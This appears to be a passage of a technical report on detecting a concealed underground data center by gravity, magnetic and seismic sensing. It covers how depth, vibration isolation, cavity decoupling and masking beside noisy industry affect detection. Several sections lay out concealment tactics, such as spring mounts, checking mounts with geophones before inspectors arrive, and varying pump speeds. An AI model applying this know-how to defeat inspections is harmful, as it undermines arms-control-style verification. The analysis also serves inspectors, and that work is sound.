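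People who claim very long-range magnetic detection tend to ignore that a dipole field weakens with the cube of distance. In April 2026, news reports credited a CIA quantum magnetometer with finding a downed American airman in Iran by detecting a heartbeat from 40 miles away. Chávez and Yao (2026), in *Quantum’s Quietest Branch*, explain that magnetic heartbeat measurements work only in shielded rooms with sensors centimeters from the body. Going from 10 cm to 40 miles would weaken a dipole field by a factor of more than 10<sup>17</sup>.

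For an inspector at 300 m, background noise from power lines and natural sources is a bigger problem than distance. Happer and colleagues thought an inspector might reduce the natural noise by measuring the vertical part of the field, because that noise should be mostly horizontal. They also expected rotating machines to produce circularly polarized fields and thought natural sources might not, but they knew of no data on this.

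### Vibration

Happer and colleagues estimate the velocity amplitude of the ground, A, at a distance R from a machine as

A = 2.5 µm/s × (100 m / R) × √(εP / 1 W) × loss

where P is the machine's vibration power and ε is its coupling, so εP is the power that enters the rock. The energy spreads over a sphere, so it falls as the square of the distance, while the amplitude falls only in proportion to distance.

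The published constant of 2.5 is too high for hard rock and would overestimate the vibration from a site in granite about threefold. It can be checked from energy conservation, since the power crossing a sphere of radius R is 4πR<sup>2</sup>ρcA<sup>2</sup>, where ρ is the density, c is the wave speed and A is the vibration velocity. For 1 W at 100 m, soil (2 g per cubic centimeter, 500 m/s) gives 2.8 µm/s, close to the published constant, while granite (2.7 g per cubic centimeter, 5,000 m/s) gives about 0.8 µm/s.

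The loss factor is e<sup>−πfR/(Qc)</sup>, where f is the frequency and Q is the quality factor, which is higher when the wave loses less energy per cycle. Happer and colleagues assume a Q of 10 to 30, typical of ground near the surface. Unweathered rock at depth usually has a higher Q, so their values may overstate the protection that depth provides.

The table below applies these formulas to the compact chamber, to a current of one ampere around the 1,000 square meter loop, and to a 50 Hz tone in granite with a Q of 30. Vibration is in nanometers per second (nm/s). The 30 m row covers only vibration because the chamber and the current loop are too large to treat as points at 30 m.

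| Distance | Gravity (µGal) | Gravity gradient (E) | Magnetic field, no absorption (pT) | Vibration from 1 W (nm/s) | Vibration from 1 mW (nm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | – | – | – | 2,600 | 82 |
| 100 m | 90 | 18 | 100 | 720 | 23 |
| 300 m | 10 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 190 | 6 |
| 600 m | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 71 | 2 |
| Sensor limit | About 10 | 0.5–1 | 0.05 in a 1 Hz band | 3 in a 1 Hz band | 3 in a 1 Hz band |

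Ambient ground vibration of −40 to −80 dB corresponds to 10 to 0.1 nm/s in a band 1 Hz wide. Even on the noisiest ground in that range, one watt of coupled power would produce seven times the noise amplitude at 600 m. On the same ground, one milliwatt would produce about twice the noise amplitude at 100 m, but less than the noise at 300 m. On the quietest ground, one milliwatt would produce more than 20 times the ambient noise amplitude at 600 m, though slightly less than the geophone's own noise. Recording a steady tone for longer could recover some of these weaker signals. The ground surface also roughly doubles the motion of a wave arriving from below, which the formula leaves out.

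Both amounts of power are tiny compared with what a data center uses. Lefdal's pumps, ventilation and other supporting equipment probably use about 3.7 MW, more than three million times as much as one watt.

Seismic noise varies so much between sites that seismologists compare it with two standard curves, which J. Peterson derived from stations around the world in the early 1990s. *Environmental Noise Challenges for the Einstein Telescope* (2026), a review for a planned underground gravitational-wave detector, describes the curves as the 10th and 90th percentiles of global seismic noise. An inspector could use them to judge in advance whether a suspected site is quiet enough for instruments to detect a weak source.

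### Surface waves and high frequencies

Machines on the surface produce surface waves, which travel along the ground and spread in two dimensions instead of three, so their amplitude falls only as the square root of distance. Between 100 m and 10 km, spreading weakens a surface wave 10-fold and a wave traveling through the rock 100-fold, so surface waves usually carry the vibration of trains and factories the farthest.

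A deep machine produces very little of this long-range signal, because the motion of a surface wave mostly dies away within about one wavelength of the surface and a source below that layer can barely excite it. In granite, a 50 Hz surface wave is about 54 m long. A source 300 m down is more than five wavelengths deep and would excite the wave at roughly a millionth of the amplitude of a similar source at the surface. At 10 Hz the wavelength is about 270 m, and the amplitude would be 6 or 7 percent of that from a surface source. Hills and layers in the ground convert some of the rising waves into surface waves, so the fraction at 50 Hz is probably well above a millionth.

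Rock absorbs high frequencies more strongly because they go through more cycles over the same distance. After 600 m of granite with a Q of 30, a 10 Hz tone keeps 88 percent of its amplitude, a 50 Hz tone 53 percent and a 250 Hz tone only 4 percent. Soil is far more absorbent. At 250 Hz, 20 m of soil with a Q of 10 absorbs as much as the 600 m of granite. Imaging suffers most because resolving a tunnel requires short wavelengths, which must pass through the overburden twice.

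### A sensor overhead and a sensor far away

These losses support the common view that depth hides a site much more effectively from imaging and distant sensors than from a geophone directly overhead. The geophone does not have to be placed precisely. If a site is 600 m deep, a surface sensor 600 m to one side is only 41 percent farther from it than one directly overhead.

Depth also shrinks the area each geophone covers. A geophone with a range of 1 km covers 3.1 square kilometers if the site is at the surface, but only 2.0 if the site is 600 m down. A nationwide search, already impractical, would therefore need over 50 percent more geophones. An inspector searching around one suspected mountain could compensate with a few extra geophones.

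Field measurements show that vibration from underground reaches the surface, but the sources were louder or more complicated than a data center. Happer and colleagues describe a geophone and a laser that both detected a 1 MW tunnel boring machine about 50 m below. *Environmental Measurements in the Sedrun Access Shaft to the Gotthard Base Tunnel* (2026) reports vibration at the top and bottom of a shaft in the Swiss Alps. Peaks appeared at about 7 Hz from cooling and ventilation equipment, at 16.7 Hz from the trains' power supply and at 50 Hz from the grid. The two electrical peaks were stronger at the bottom, as was the overall noise above 20 Hz, which is consistent with a source in the tunnel. Equipment at the top could also have contributed to the vibration there, so the measurements don't show how much came up through the rock.

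A gravimeter directly overhead could not detect the compact chamber at 600 m, because the signal there is a quarter of the practical detection limit. A magnetic sensor overhead is more likely to detect the chamber in granite than in shale, provided there are few power lines nearby.

### The 2,000-foot recommendation

A depth of 600 m is close to the 2,000 feet (610 m) of overburden that American studies recommended for military bunkers. *Deeply Buried Facilities* (Sepp, 2000), a US Air Force paper, stresses that this meant 2,000 feet to the surface in every direction, including through the side of a mountain. Sepp cites a 1961 memorandum on underground command centers by the MITRE Corporation, a US defense research organization. The memorandum based its figure on theoretical models and described it as "not so conclusive as to stand as fact".

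The purpose was to survive a nuclear attack. Sepp thought so much rock might be unnecessary against most threats, and it is no better justified for concealment. The compact chamber's gravity signal falls to the practical detection limit at about half that depth. Vibration has no comparable cutoff, since a machine that puts 1 W into granite would still be detectable from 610 m.

### What depth costs the concealer

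Tunneling into a mountain is the easiest way to get 600 m of rock overhead. In flat country, builders need either a vertical shaft, with a hoist to lower every rack and transformer, or a long ramp. A ramp that drops 1 m in every 8 m would be almost 5 km long to reach that depth.

Digging a long entrance produces a lot of spoil, the broken rock that must be hidden. The designs Sepp describes have an entry tunnel 16 feet (4.9 m) wide and 8,000 feet (2.4 km) long, so that a blast wave weakens before it reaches the facility. A Boston water project with tunnels of the same width expected about 650,000 cubic meters of spoil from 17 miles (27 km) of tunnel. At that rate, the entry tunnel would produce about 58,000 cubic meters. The data hall would produce slightly more, so adding the tunnel would nearly double the spoil.

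A deeper site would also take longer to dig. Sepp gives a peak rate of about 50 m a day for the Channel Tunnel, but in his notes one British crew averaged 55 m a week in 1989 and 195 m a week in 1990. At those average rates, the entry tunnel would take between three and ten months. Happer and colleagues expected a boring machine to produce the strongest vibration of any underground source, so the extra digging would prolong the site's loudest phase.

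Depth also makes a data center harder to cool and build. Rock in most continental areas warms by about 25 to 30°C per kilometer, so at 600 m it is 15 to 18°C warmer than near the surface and less useful for cooling. If cooling pipes ran straight up to the surface, the water at the bottom would be under nearly 60 atmospheres of pressure. The MITRE memorandum also limited chambers at that depth to 40 feet wide and 45 feet high (about 12 by 14 m), slightly smaller than the streets at Lefdal, so a large site would need many of them.

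The long tunnel also helps the concealer by enlarging the area an inspector must search. If the inspector knows only where the entrance is, a site at the end of a 2.4 km tunnel could be anywhere within about 19 square kilometers. Around a dozen geophones could cover that area if each could detect the site from 1 km. A gravity survey with stations 150 m apart would need about 830 points, which would take roughly three weeks at the pace of Shettell and colleagues. At their accuracy, the survey would miss the compact chamber if it were deeper than about 180 m.

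### Boreholes, arrays and optical fibers

An inspector with access to the ground above a site can get sensors closer by lowering them into a borehole. A 300 m borehole halves the distance to a site 600 m down. Counting only the effect of spreading, this doubles the vibration. It also makes the gravity signal four times as strong, and the gravity gradient and magnetic field eight times as strong. The compact chamber's gravity signal would rise from 2.5 µGal to 10 µGal, just enough to detect. *Magneto-optical trapping in a near-suface borehole* notes that borehole gravity measurements are slower than other techniques, mainly because the instrument has to average out natural vibration.

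The ground is also quieter at depth. *Characterization of the seismic environment at the Sanford Underground Laboratory, South Dakota* (2010) reports that noise above 1 Hz in the former Homestake mine was about ten times weaker at 4,100 feet (1,250 m) than at 300 feet (91 m). Ventilation equipment in the mine still produced narrow peaks of noise that drifted in frequency near 5 and 10 Hz.

Even a deep borehole does not remove human noise. *First results from a borehole network for the seismic characterization* (2026) covers four boreholes, 250 to 320 m deep, at a candidate site for the Einstein Telescope. Between 2 and 15 Hz, noise was 5 to 8 dB higher at midday than at night. The boreholes were between tens of meters and about 2 km from a railway, but their background noise was almost the same once the researchers excluded short disturbances. Excluding them left only 37 and 42 percent of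 the recordings at the two noisiest stations. An inspector near a railway or road could also exclude short disturbances, but would need to record for longer.

Boreholes also improve imaging, because waves can travel sideways through the suspected site from a source in one hole to receivers in another. A 1982 US Army report ranked crosshole radar, crosshole seismic surveys and borehole gravity among the best methods for detailed tunnel surveys. To use these methods, searchers need a fairly good idea of where to drill.

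An inspector can use more sensors at the surface. Combining 100 geophones improves the signal-to-noise ratio by about 20 dB if the noise at each one is independent. Happer and colleagues recommend spacing them less than 400 to 1,200 m apart, depending on the rock's Q. An array locates a machine's horizontal position more reliably than its depth. Where inspectors have no ground access, Sepp suggests dropping spike-mounted sensors from aircraft.

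An instrument can measure vibration along an optical fiber by sending laser pulses down it and recording how the light scattered back changes. Every few meters of cable act as a separate sensor, and one cable can cover tens of kilometers of ground or run the full length of a borehole. Each sensor is usually noisier than a good geophone, so the main advantage is that thousands of them can be combined.

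### Looking upward at Oak Ridge

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported a different borehole method in 2026. They placed the sound source below the tunnel and recorded the vibration above ground, instead of sending sound down from the surface. The laboratory's *Underground acoustic signals reveal hidden tunnels* describes the field test, and *ORNL Researchers Detect Tunnels by Sending Sound Upward*, from ASNT, a professional society for nondestructive testing, gives the dimensions in metric units.

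The team installed a steel tunnel 12.2 m long about 3 m below the surface. Before and after installing it, they lowered a sound source through vertical boreholes to depths of up to 9.1 m and recorded the vibration with an array of geophones. The geophones consistently picked up a subharmonic, a tone at a lower frequency than the source, but only when the tunnel was present and the source was beneath it. An inspector might therefore be able to estimate a tunnel's depth by moving the source up and down.

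The before-and-after comparison makes the result fairly convincing for that tunnel in that soil, but it is less clear whether the effect would occur in a rock cavern. The researchers attribute the subharmonic to sound bending around the tunnel, yet bending alone does not change a wave's frequency. Something in the system must have responded nonlinearly, perhaps the steel wall moving against the soil, and an unlined hall in granite might not respond that way. The team plans to test other soil types and to study whether the signal's timing and strength could produce more detailed images.

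Oak Ridge National Laboratory is also studying whether combined seismic and gravity data can reveal voids. The project's web page, *Geophysical Signatures for Underground Structures*, says that current detection relies on "random tips and human intelligence".

Using the upward method on a deep site would take far more drilling than the 9 m holes in Tennessee. For a hall 300 m down, the source would have to be deeper than 300 m and underneath the hall, so an inspector would need to know roughly where the hall is. An inspector with permission to drill there could also drill straight into the hall.

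## Vibration isolation: keeping machine motion out of the rock

Depth weakens vibration less than it weakens any other signal, so a concealer has good reason to stop vibration before it enters the rock. In theory, soft springs under a pump running at 1,500 rpm cut the force on the floor 68-fold. Moving the same pump from 30 m to 600 m deep cuts its vibration at the surface only 20-fold through spreading, and costs far more than the springs.

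Real mounts usually perform worse than theory predicts, because pipes, cables and air carry vibration around the springs. Hard rock partly makes up for this, since the same force shakes granite much less than it shakes soil.

### How vibration gets out of a machine

A rotating machine shakes because its moving parts are never perfectly balanced. A motor at 1,500 rpm pushes on its supports 25 times a second, which produces a 25 Hz tone. If it drives a pump with six blades, the blades add a second tone at 150 Hz as they pass the outlet. A transformer has no moving parts, but its steel core stretches and shrinks slightly twice in every cycle of the current.

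Vibration enters the rock most directly through the bolts and feet under the machine. It also travels through pipes, which usually hang from brackets fixed to the wall or roof. A flexible joint interrupts the metal of the pipe, but the water inside still carries pressure pulses past it. Ducts and cable trays can also rigidly connect a spring-mounted machine to the surrounding rock.

Machine vibration passes into the rock much less easily through air. When sound strikes granite head-on, only about 0.01% of its energy enters the rock, and sound that arrives more than a few degrees off head-on is almost entirely reflected.

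Some vibration leaves the site without entering the rock. Happer and colleagues list ventilation openings, transformers, power lines and exposed water pipes among the surfaces whose motion a laser could measure from a distance, and expect them to move at around 1 µm/s. Springs under a pump do little to reduce the vibration carried by a water pipe that runs from the pump out through the tunnel entrance.

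### The theory of a spring mount

Suppose a machine of mass m stands on springs with a total stiffness k, and its rotor pushes up and down with a force F at frequency f. By Newton's second law, the springs compress and stretch by F / (k − m(2πf)<sup>2</sup>). They press on the floor with k times that distance. Dividing this force by F gives the transmissibility, the fraction of the machine's force that reaches the floor:

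T = 1 / |1 − (f / f<sub>0</sub>)<sup>2</sup>|

Here f<sub>0</sub> = √(k/m) / 2π is the natural frequency, at which the machine would bounce if someone pushed it down and let go. A mount with a natural frequency of 3 Hz is fairly soft and sags about 28 mm under the machine's weight. At 25 Hz the machine runs 8.3 times faster than the mount's natural frequency, so T is 1/68, or about 1.5 percent. The mount therefore reduces the vibration by 37 dB, compared with 26 dB for the spreading between 30 m and 600 m. A concealer who uses both gets a reduction of 63 dB.

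Below about 1.4 times its natural frequency, or 4.2 Hz in this case, a mount passes more force to the floor than the machine would without springs. At 3 Hz, the natural frequency, the formula gives an infinite force, but in practice damping limits it, because friction or rubber in the mount turns some of the motion into heat.

Damping makes a mount less effective at higher frequencies, because the friction that damps the machine's motion also passes some force to the floor. Engineers measure damping as a share of the critical amount, at which a displaced machine would settle back without bouncing. With 5 percent of critical damping, the 3 Hz mount would pass 1.9 percent of the force at 25 Hz instead of 1.5 percent.

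A two-stage mount places the machine on springs above a heavy frame, which also stands on springs. Well above the natural frequencies, doubling the vibration frequency cuts the transmitted force to a sixteenth, compared with a quarter for a single stage. The table gives the theoretical reductions for a single-stage 3 Hz mount and for a two-stage version in which the frame weighs as much as the machine and both sets of springs are equally stiff.

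| Source | Frequency | Springs only | Springs with 5% damping | Two stages, no damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fan, 300 rpm | 5 Hz | 5 dB | 5 dB | 8 dB louder |
| Fan, 600 rpm | 10 Hz | 20 dB | 20 dB | 39 dB |
| Pump, 1,500 rpm | 25 Hz | 37 dB | 34 dB | 73 dB |
| Pump, 3,000 rpm | 50 Hz | 49 dB | 43 dB | 98 dB |
| Transformer on a 50 Hz grid | 100 Hz | 61 dB | 50 dB | 122 dB |

The two-stage mount makes the slow fan louder because the second set of springs adds a second natural frequency, at 4.9 Hz.

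Submarine builders use two-stage mounts, called rafts, to keep machinery noise out of the sea. A raft can carry several machines, so its frame can be heavy without doubling the total weight. Navies keep their measured results secret. They also remove noise at the source where they can. For example, the reactors of American Ohio-class submarines can run at reduced power with the main coolant pumps switched off. A data center at full load has no such quiet mode, because it constantly produces heat that must be removed.

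### Why installations fall short

No installation achieves 98 or 122 dB, because even a small amount of vibration bypassing the springs soon exceeds what passes through them. If a rigid pipe carries 5 percent of a pump's force into the wall, the total reduction cannot be much better than 26 dB, however soft the mount. Spreading alone reduces vibration by about that much between 30 m and 600 m. A second stage of springs would add nothing until someone fixed the pipe.

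A few faulty mounts can transmit more vibration into the rock than many good ones. If 99 of 100 identical pumps sit on springs that reduce the force 68-fold, and the last pump's mount has seized or touches the floor, that pump supplies about 98 percent of the vibrational power entering the rock. Rubber hardens with age, debris collects under springs, and maintenance crews replace flexible joints with whatever fits, so the number of faults tends to grow unless someone keeps checking.

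Starting and stopping also increase vibration, because every machine has to pass through its mount's natural frequency on the way to and from full speed. The imbalance force is much smaller at low speed, but with 5 percent damping, the 1,500 rpm pump would still shake the floor with about eight times as much force at 3 Hz as at its normal speed if it stayed at 3 Hz long enough for the vibration to build up. A pump that accelerates quickly would transmit less force.

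Transformers are hard to isolate, despite the large reductions in the table. A big one weighs a hundred metric tons or more, so builders often put it on stiff pads instead of soft springs, and its thick conductors and cooling pipes can carry vibration around the pads. Springs also isolate less at 100 Hz than the formula predicts, because they have mass and vibrate along their length.

Isolation does not quiet the excavation, because a tunnel boring machine has to press its cutters against the rock. Happer and colleagues reproduce a 1995 geophone trace in which the vibration drops sharply when the operators shut such a machine down.

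### How liquid cooling changes the machinery

The easiest way to keep machine vibration out of the rock is to run fewer machines. Teague and colleagues report that cooling and air handling have historically used 25 to 40 percent of the electricity in air-cooled data centers. At a site drawing 150 MW, this would mean 38 to 60 MW for compressors, fans and pumps. Microsoft's Project Natick, which sank a computer rack off California in 2015 and cooled it with seawater, used only 3 percent of its power for cooling. The same share of 150 MW would be 4.5 MW, although a single rack 11 m down in the sea is an optimistic comparison for a mine.

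Cutting the machinery's power tenfold would reduce its total vibration by about 10 dB if the remaining machines were similar. This is useful, but much less than good springs can achieve. Piping liquid directly to the chips also removes most of the server fans, and a supply of cold water removes the need for chillers, whose compressors are among the noisier machines in a data center. The transformers hum as before, and there may be more pumps, since the liquid has to reach every rack.

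### Quiet observatories and noisy machines

Gravitational-wave observatories offer some of the best measurements of machinery vibration in rock. They detect ripples in space by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors, so their builders carefully isolate the mirrors from vibration. At KAGRA, an observatory inside a Japanese mountain, the mirrors hang from chains of filters and pendulums about 13 m tall. The chains work on the same principle as a spring mount under a machine, but they keep the rock's motion from reaching the mirrors.

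KAGRA's main halls lie at least 200 m below the surface in gneiss, a hard rock. In late 2019, Badaracco, De Rossi and colleagues moved a seismometer along the tunnels, leaving it in each position for a day or two. Near the central station, they recorded extra noise between 20 and 100 Hz, which they traced to a compressor serving a clean room (*The KAGRA underground environment and lessons for the Einstein Telescope*, 2021). They found no clear sign of this noise at the next position, 35 m away.

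This surprised the team, because the site is so quiet that even weak vibration should have been noticeable. They concluded that KAGRA's ventilation and cryogenic cooling caused no significant seismic disturbance. The compressor's noise had probably traveled through the air and shaken the nearby floor or the seismometer itself. Occasional disturbances did produce real seismic waves, but these had almost vanished from the recordings beyond 500 m.

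By contrast, Badaracco and colleagues report that equipment at the surface observatories Virgo, in Italy, and LIGO, in the United States, produces most of the ambient noise there between 10 and 20 Hz, and that this noise travels through the ground as seismic waves. At 10 Hz, the seismic spectrum at KAGRA is about a hundredth of Virgo's. The team suggests that KAGRA's stiff rock takes up less vibration than the concrete slabs at surface sites, which are 1 to 2 m thick and rest on soil. They also allow that KAGRA's machines may be quieter.

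The ventilation peaks between 5 and 10 Hz in the Homestake mine and the Sedrun shaft are harder to hide. At these frequencies, a 3 Hz mount reduces vibration by only 5 to 20 dB, and rock absorbs very little. Large, slow fans may therefore be a better target for an inspector than pumps, even if the pumps use more power.

### How much motion would reach a sensor

A rough calculation supports the explanation based on stiff rock. A steady force F at frequency f, pushing on rock of density ρ, produces waves whose velocity amplitude at a distance R is approximately

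A = fF / (2ρc<sup>2</sup>R)

before absorption, where c is the speed of shear waves, which carry most of the energy. These waves travel about ten times faster in granite than in soil, and granite is denser. The same force therefore produces about 135 times less motion in granite, a reduction of 43 dB without any springs.

The force can be estimated from how well a rotor is balanced. Manufacturers commonly balance pumps so that the rotor's center of mass circles the axis at no more than 6.3 mm/s. For 200 kg of rotating parts at 25 Hz, that limit corresponds to a force of about 200 N. In granite with a shear-wave speed of 3,000 m/s, the vibration 100 m away would be about 1 nm/s.

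Without springs, the pump's vibration is a third of a geophone's noise in a 1 Hz band. Recording a steady tone for ten minutes would reduce the noise to about 0.13 nm/s, so the pump would be clearly detectable. Springs that performed as theory predicts would cut the pump's vibration to 0.015 nm/s, far below that noise. If a pipe carried 5 percent of the force past the springs, the vibration would be about 0.05 nm/s, and the recording would have to last four or five hours before the tone was twice as strong as the noise. At 600 m, spreading alone would reduce the vibration of a pump without springs to about 0.17 nm/s, slightly above the noise after ten minutes. Absorption in granite with a Q of 30 would reduce it further to about 0.1 nm/s, slightly below the noise.

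These figures are much lower than those in the depth section, which considered one watt and one milliwatt of coupled power. A force of 200 N puts only about 0.4 microwatts into granite, so supplying a milliwatt would take 2,500 such pumps, or one machine exerting 50 times the force. The estimate leaves out bearing faults, pulsing water and poor alignment, which could increase the force several times. Piston engines can also exert much more force than a pump, and a site on soil or heavily fractured rock would be easier to detect.

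Koopmanschap and Barten's view that damping could defeat vibration sensing is therefore plausible for well-maintained pumps in hard rock. The damping needed is fairly modest, perhaps 20 to 40 dB, but nearly every significant machine would need it. Hiding the vibration would be much harder at a site that generated its own power with engines.

### What an inspector can recover

An inspector's main advantage is that the machines keep running. In principle, recording a steady tone for a day instead of a second improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 49 dB, more than the 37 dB that the springs remove. In practice, tones drift because grid frequency varies by a few hundredths of a hertz and most motors follow it, but even a ten-minute recording gives the full improvement only if the tone stays within about 0.002 Hz.

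Duckworth's *Counter Underground Facilities*, a set of slides from the US defense research agency DARPA, describes a network of acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic sensors that accounts for frequency drift by tracking it. A separate magnetic sensor picks up the 60 Hz grid signal as a reference, and the software compares the other recordings with it and follows individual tones as they shift. This method suits transformers especially well, because their hum stays at exactly twice the grid frequency.

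All transformers on the same grid hum in step with the grid's frequency. Tracking that frequency can raise the hum above random noise, but only an array of sensors can show that it comes from under a particular hill. A site with its own generators would no longer blend in with other transformers, because its frequency would drift independently of the grid's. A concealer could also vary the speed of the pumps, which would spread their tones but leave the transformers' hum unchanged.

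A sensor in a borehole could detect weaker vibrations than one at the surface. According to *Response of the underground environment of the KAGRA observatory against the air-pressure* (2022), seismic noise above 1 Hz is about 100 times lower in underground facilities than at the surface, so an inspector could gain up to 40 dB of sensitivity with an instrument much quieter than an ordinary geophone.

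### Cavity decoupling

People who discuss hidden underground activity sometimes cite a 70-fold reduction achieved by cavity decoupling, which muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. That reduction is 37 dB, coincidentally the same as for the spring mount in the example.

When a nuclear device explodes in close contact with rock, it melts and crushes the rock around it and permanently deforms a much larger region. Seismic waves start from the outer edge of that region. In a big enough cavity, the gas spreads the pressure over the whole wall, and the rock only flexes and springs back. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) calls an explosion "fully" decoupled if it does not stress the rock beyond its elastic limit. Some waves still escape, and a larger cavity would not reduce them further, because doubling the volume would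 roughly halve the pressure but the pressure would act on twice the volume.

The United States tested the idea with two explosions in a salt dome in Mississippi. The Salmon explosion, on October 22, 1964, had a yield of 5.3 kilotons and left a cavity about 17 m in radius at a depth of about 830 m. On December 3, 1966, the Sterling explosion went off inside that cavity with a yield of 0.38 kilotons, or 0.35 by an earlier estimate.

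Davis (1968), in *Analysis of Ground Motion and Containment, Sterling Event*, scaled Salmon down to Sterling's yield and compared recordings of the two explosions from stations 18 and 32 km away. The cavity reduced ground velocity about 200-fold between 2 and 5 Hz, but only about 15-fold at 29 Hz. Twenty years later, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment put the reduction at about 70-fold at low frequencies and 7-fold at 20 Hz. By then, seismologists agreed on the 70-fold figure, which also matched a 1985 nuclear experiment in tuff, a softer volcanic rock.

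Theory also fits the results. An early analysis of Sterling found that theory and measurement differed by a factor of four on the frequency above which the explosion's seismic signal weakens. *Sterling revisited* traced this to not accounting properly for noise and found almost perfect agreement. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* describes the Soviet Union's own pair of explosions, in a salt dome at Azgir in 1971 and 1976.

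The cavity has to be large. OTA estimates a minimum radius of 25 m for one kiloton in salt, or about 65,000 cubic meters, somewhat more than the 50,000 cubic meter data hall used as an example in the section on depth. For one kiloton, a cavity 2 m in radius makes the signal stronger than it would be with no cavity, because less energy goes into melting rock. The radius has to exceed about 4 m before the cavity weakens the signal.

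### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On February 6, 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of using decoupling to hide nuclear tests. His speech, which he placed on the record of the Conference on Disarmament in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026), gave June 22, 2020 as the date of one test. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*) and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing.

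The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the nuclear test ban, said the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. On February 17, it added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 metric tons of TNT at which it can identify a test. It said it could not determine the cause with confidence from these data alone.

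US officials put the magnitude of the alleged 2020 Chinese nuclear test at Lop Nur at 2.75 and said it was very unlikely to be anything but an explosion. In OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian group that watches for nuclear tests, agreed that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he thought a natural event was still possible. Satellite images were also inconclusive, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*.

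A decoupled test at Lop Nur would probably have been muffled less than the Sterling test. China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock, and Liang cites the National Research Council's estimate that decoupling in rock reduces the apparent yield only 20- to 40-fold.

The dispute has prompted new experiments. On September 30, 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test. Researchers will have to interpret the results with care, because a 1959 series with conventional explosives at first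 overstated the effect of decoupling. It seemed to reduce the signal 100- to 150-fold, but OTA explains that such explosives release their energy less efficiently in a large cavity, and that correcting for this lowered the estimate to about 70-fold.

### Explosions and continuous machines

The 70-fold reduction does not apply to a data center, because a pump never stresses rock anywhere near its elastic limit. A 200 N force on a one-square-meter footing produces a stress of 200 pascals, while sound granite can withstand more than 100 million. Putting the pump in a larger hall does not muffle it, because there is no crushed zone to eliminate.

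Springs work poorly at a few hertz, where cavity decoupling works best, but they improve as the frequency rises. Cavity decoupling works much less well at 20 Hz and above, where many machines produce their tones.

An inspector who suspects that a hill hides a data center can return with more geophones, move them closer and record for weeks. The 2020 event, by contrast, was over in seconds, and nobody can record it again with better instruments.

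Someone hiding a data center can also learn by trial and error, which a nuclear tester can hardly do. The National Research Council thought uncertainty about the amount of decoupling would be a serious technical obstacle, since the tester learns the amount only after the explosion has sent its waves around the world. A data center's operator could put geophones on the hillside, switch on one pump at a time and fix any mount that performed badly before an inspector arrived. The operator would have to keep repeating the check for as long as the machines ran.

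## Masking: hiding beside noisy industry

A sensor can detect vibration that gets past the springs only if it stands out from the ambient noise. A concealer can raise that noise by building beside a smelter, a paper mill or a working mine. Random noise only delays detection of a strong, steady tone, because an inspector can record for longer. Neighboring machines of the same kind as the data center's are a much better mask. Unlike thick rock, a busy industrial site also provides an explanation for heavy power lines and truck traffic.

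### When one source hides another

Nearby industry masks a data center only if their signals overlap in frequency, place and time. A crusher that shakes the ground at 5 Hz doesn't hide a transformer humming at 100 Hz, because a simple filter can separate the two signals. If a mill closes at night, the data center is exposed until morning, because training runs continue overnight.

Distance from the masking source matters most for magnetic fields, which weaken with the cube of distance. Suppose a sensor is 100 m above a hidden site and a nearby mill has 100 times the site's magnetic moment. At the sensor, the mill's field matches or exceeds the site's only if the mill is within about 460 m. If the mill is 1 km away, its field is a tenth as strong as the site's. Vibration from surface machines carries much farther, so a mill can raise seismic noise over a wider area than magnetic noise.

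### Recording through random noise

Conveyors, falling ore and traffic produce broadband noise, which is spread over many frequencies. The amplitude of this noise grows with the square root of the width of the band, so seismologists can express it in micrometers per second per root hertz. A recording that lasts T seconds can isolate a band about 1/T Hz wide. If the noise has a density n, the amount left in that band is n/√T, while a steady tone keeps its full amplitude A. The two are equal when

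T = (n / A)<sup>2</sup>

A tone of 0.01 µm/s under noise of 1 µm/s per root hertz therefore equals the noise after 10,000 seconds of recording, or just under three hours. Recording for four times as long makes the tone twice as strong as the noise. This is a severe test, because the noise has 100 times the highest amplitude that Happer and colleagues give for ordinary sites.

The table also applies the formula to weaker tones, using the 1,500 rpm pump from the section on vibration isolation, 100 m away in granite. The last column assumes the neighbor's noise falls to a tenth of its amplitude. It leaves out the sensor's own noise, which is far lower.

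| Source of the tone | Amplitude (nm/s) | Parity under 1 µm/s per root hertz | Parity under 0.1 µm/s per root hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.2 mW of coupled power | 10 | 2.8 hours | 100 seconds |
| Pump without springs | 1 | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| Pump on springs, with a rigid pipe | 0.05 | 13 years | 46 days |
| Pump on springs that work as theory predicts | 0.015 | 140 years | 1.4 years |

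Mounting machines on springs makes background noise a better mask, because the recording time needed to detect a tone grows with the square of the factor by which the springs weaken it. Springs that weaken the pump's vibration 68-fold make the necessary recording about 4,600 times longer. Broadband noise is therefore a good mask for a site that has already removed most of its vibration, but not for one with stiffly mounted machines.

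### Slip and drift

These times assume the tone stays at one frequency. A 10,000-second recording isolates a band 0.0001 Hz wide, so the frequency of a 25 Hz tone would have to stay constant to within four parts in a million for nearly three hours.

Few motors are that steady. Most industrial pumps use induction motors, which turn slightly slower than the magnetic field that drives them. The difference, called slip, is often about 1 percent at full load and increases when the motor works harder. On a 50 Hz grid, a motor whose field turns 25 times a second turns its shaft 24.75 times a second at 1 percent slip. If a valve closes or a filter clogs and the slip changes to 1.1 percent, the tone shifts by 0.025 Hz, which is 250 times the width of the band.

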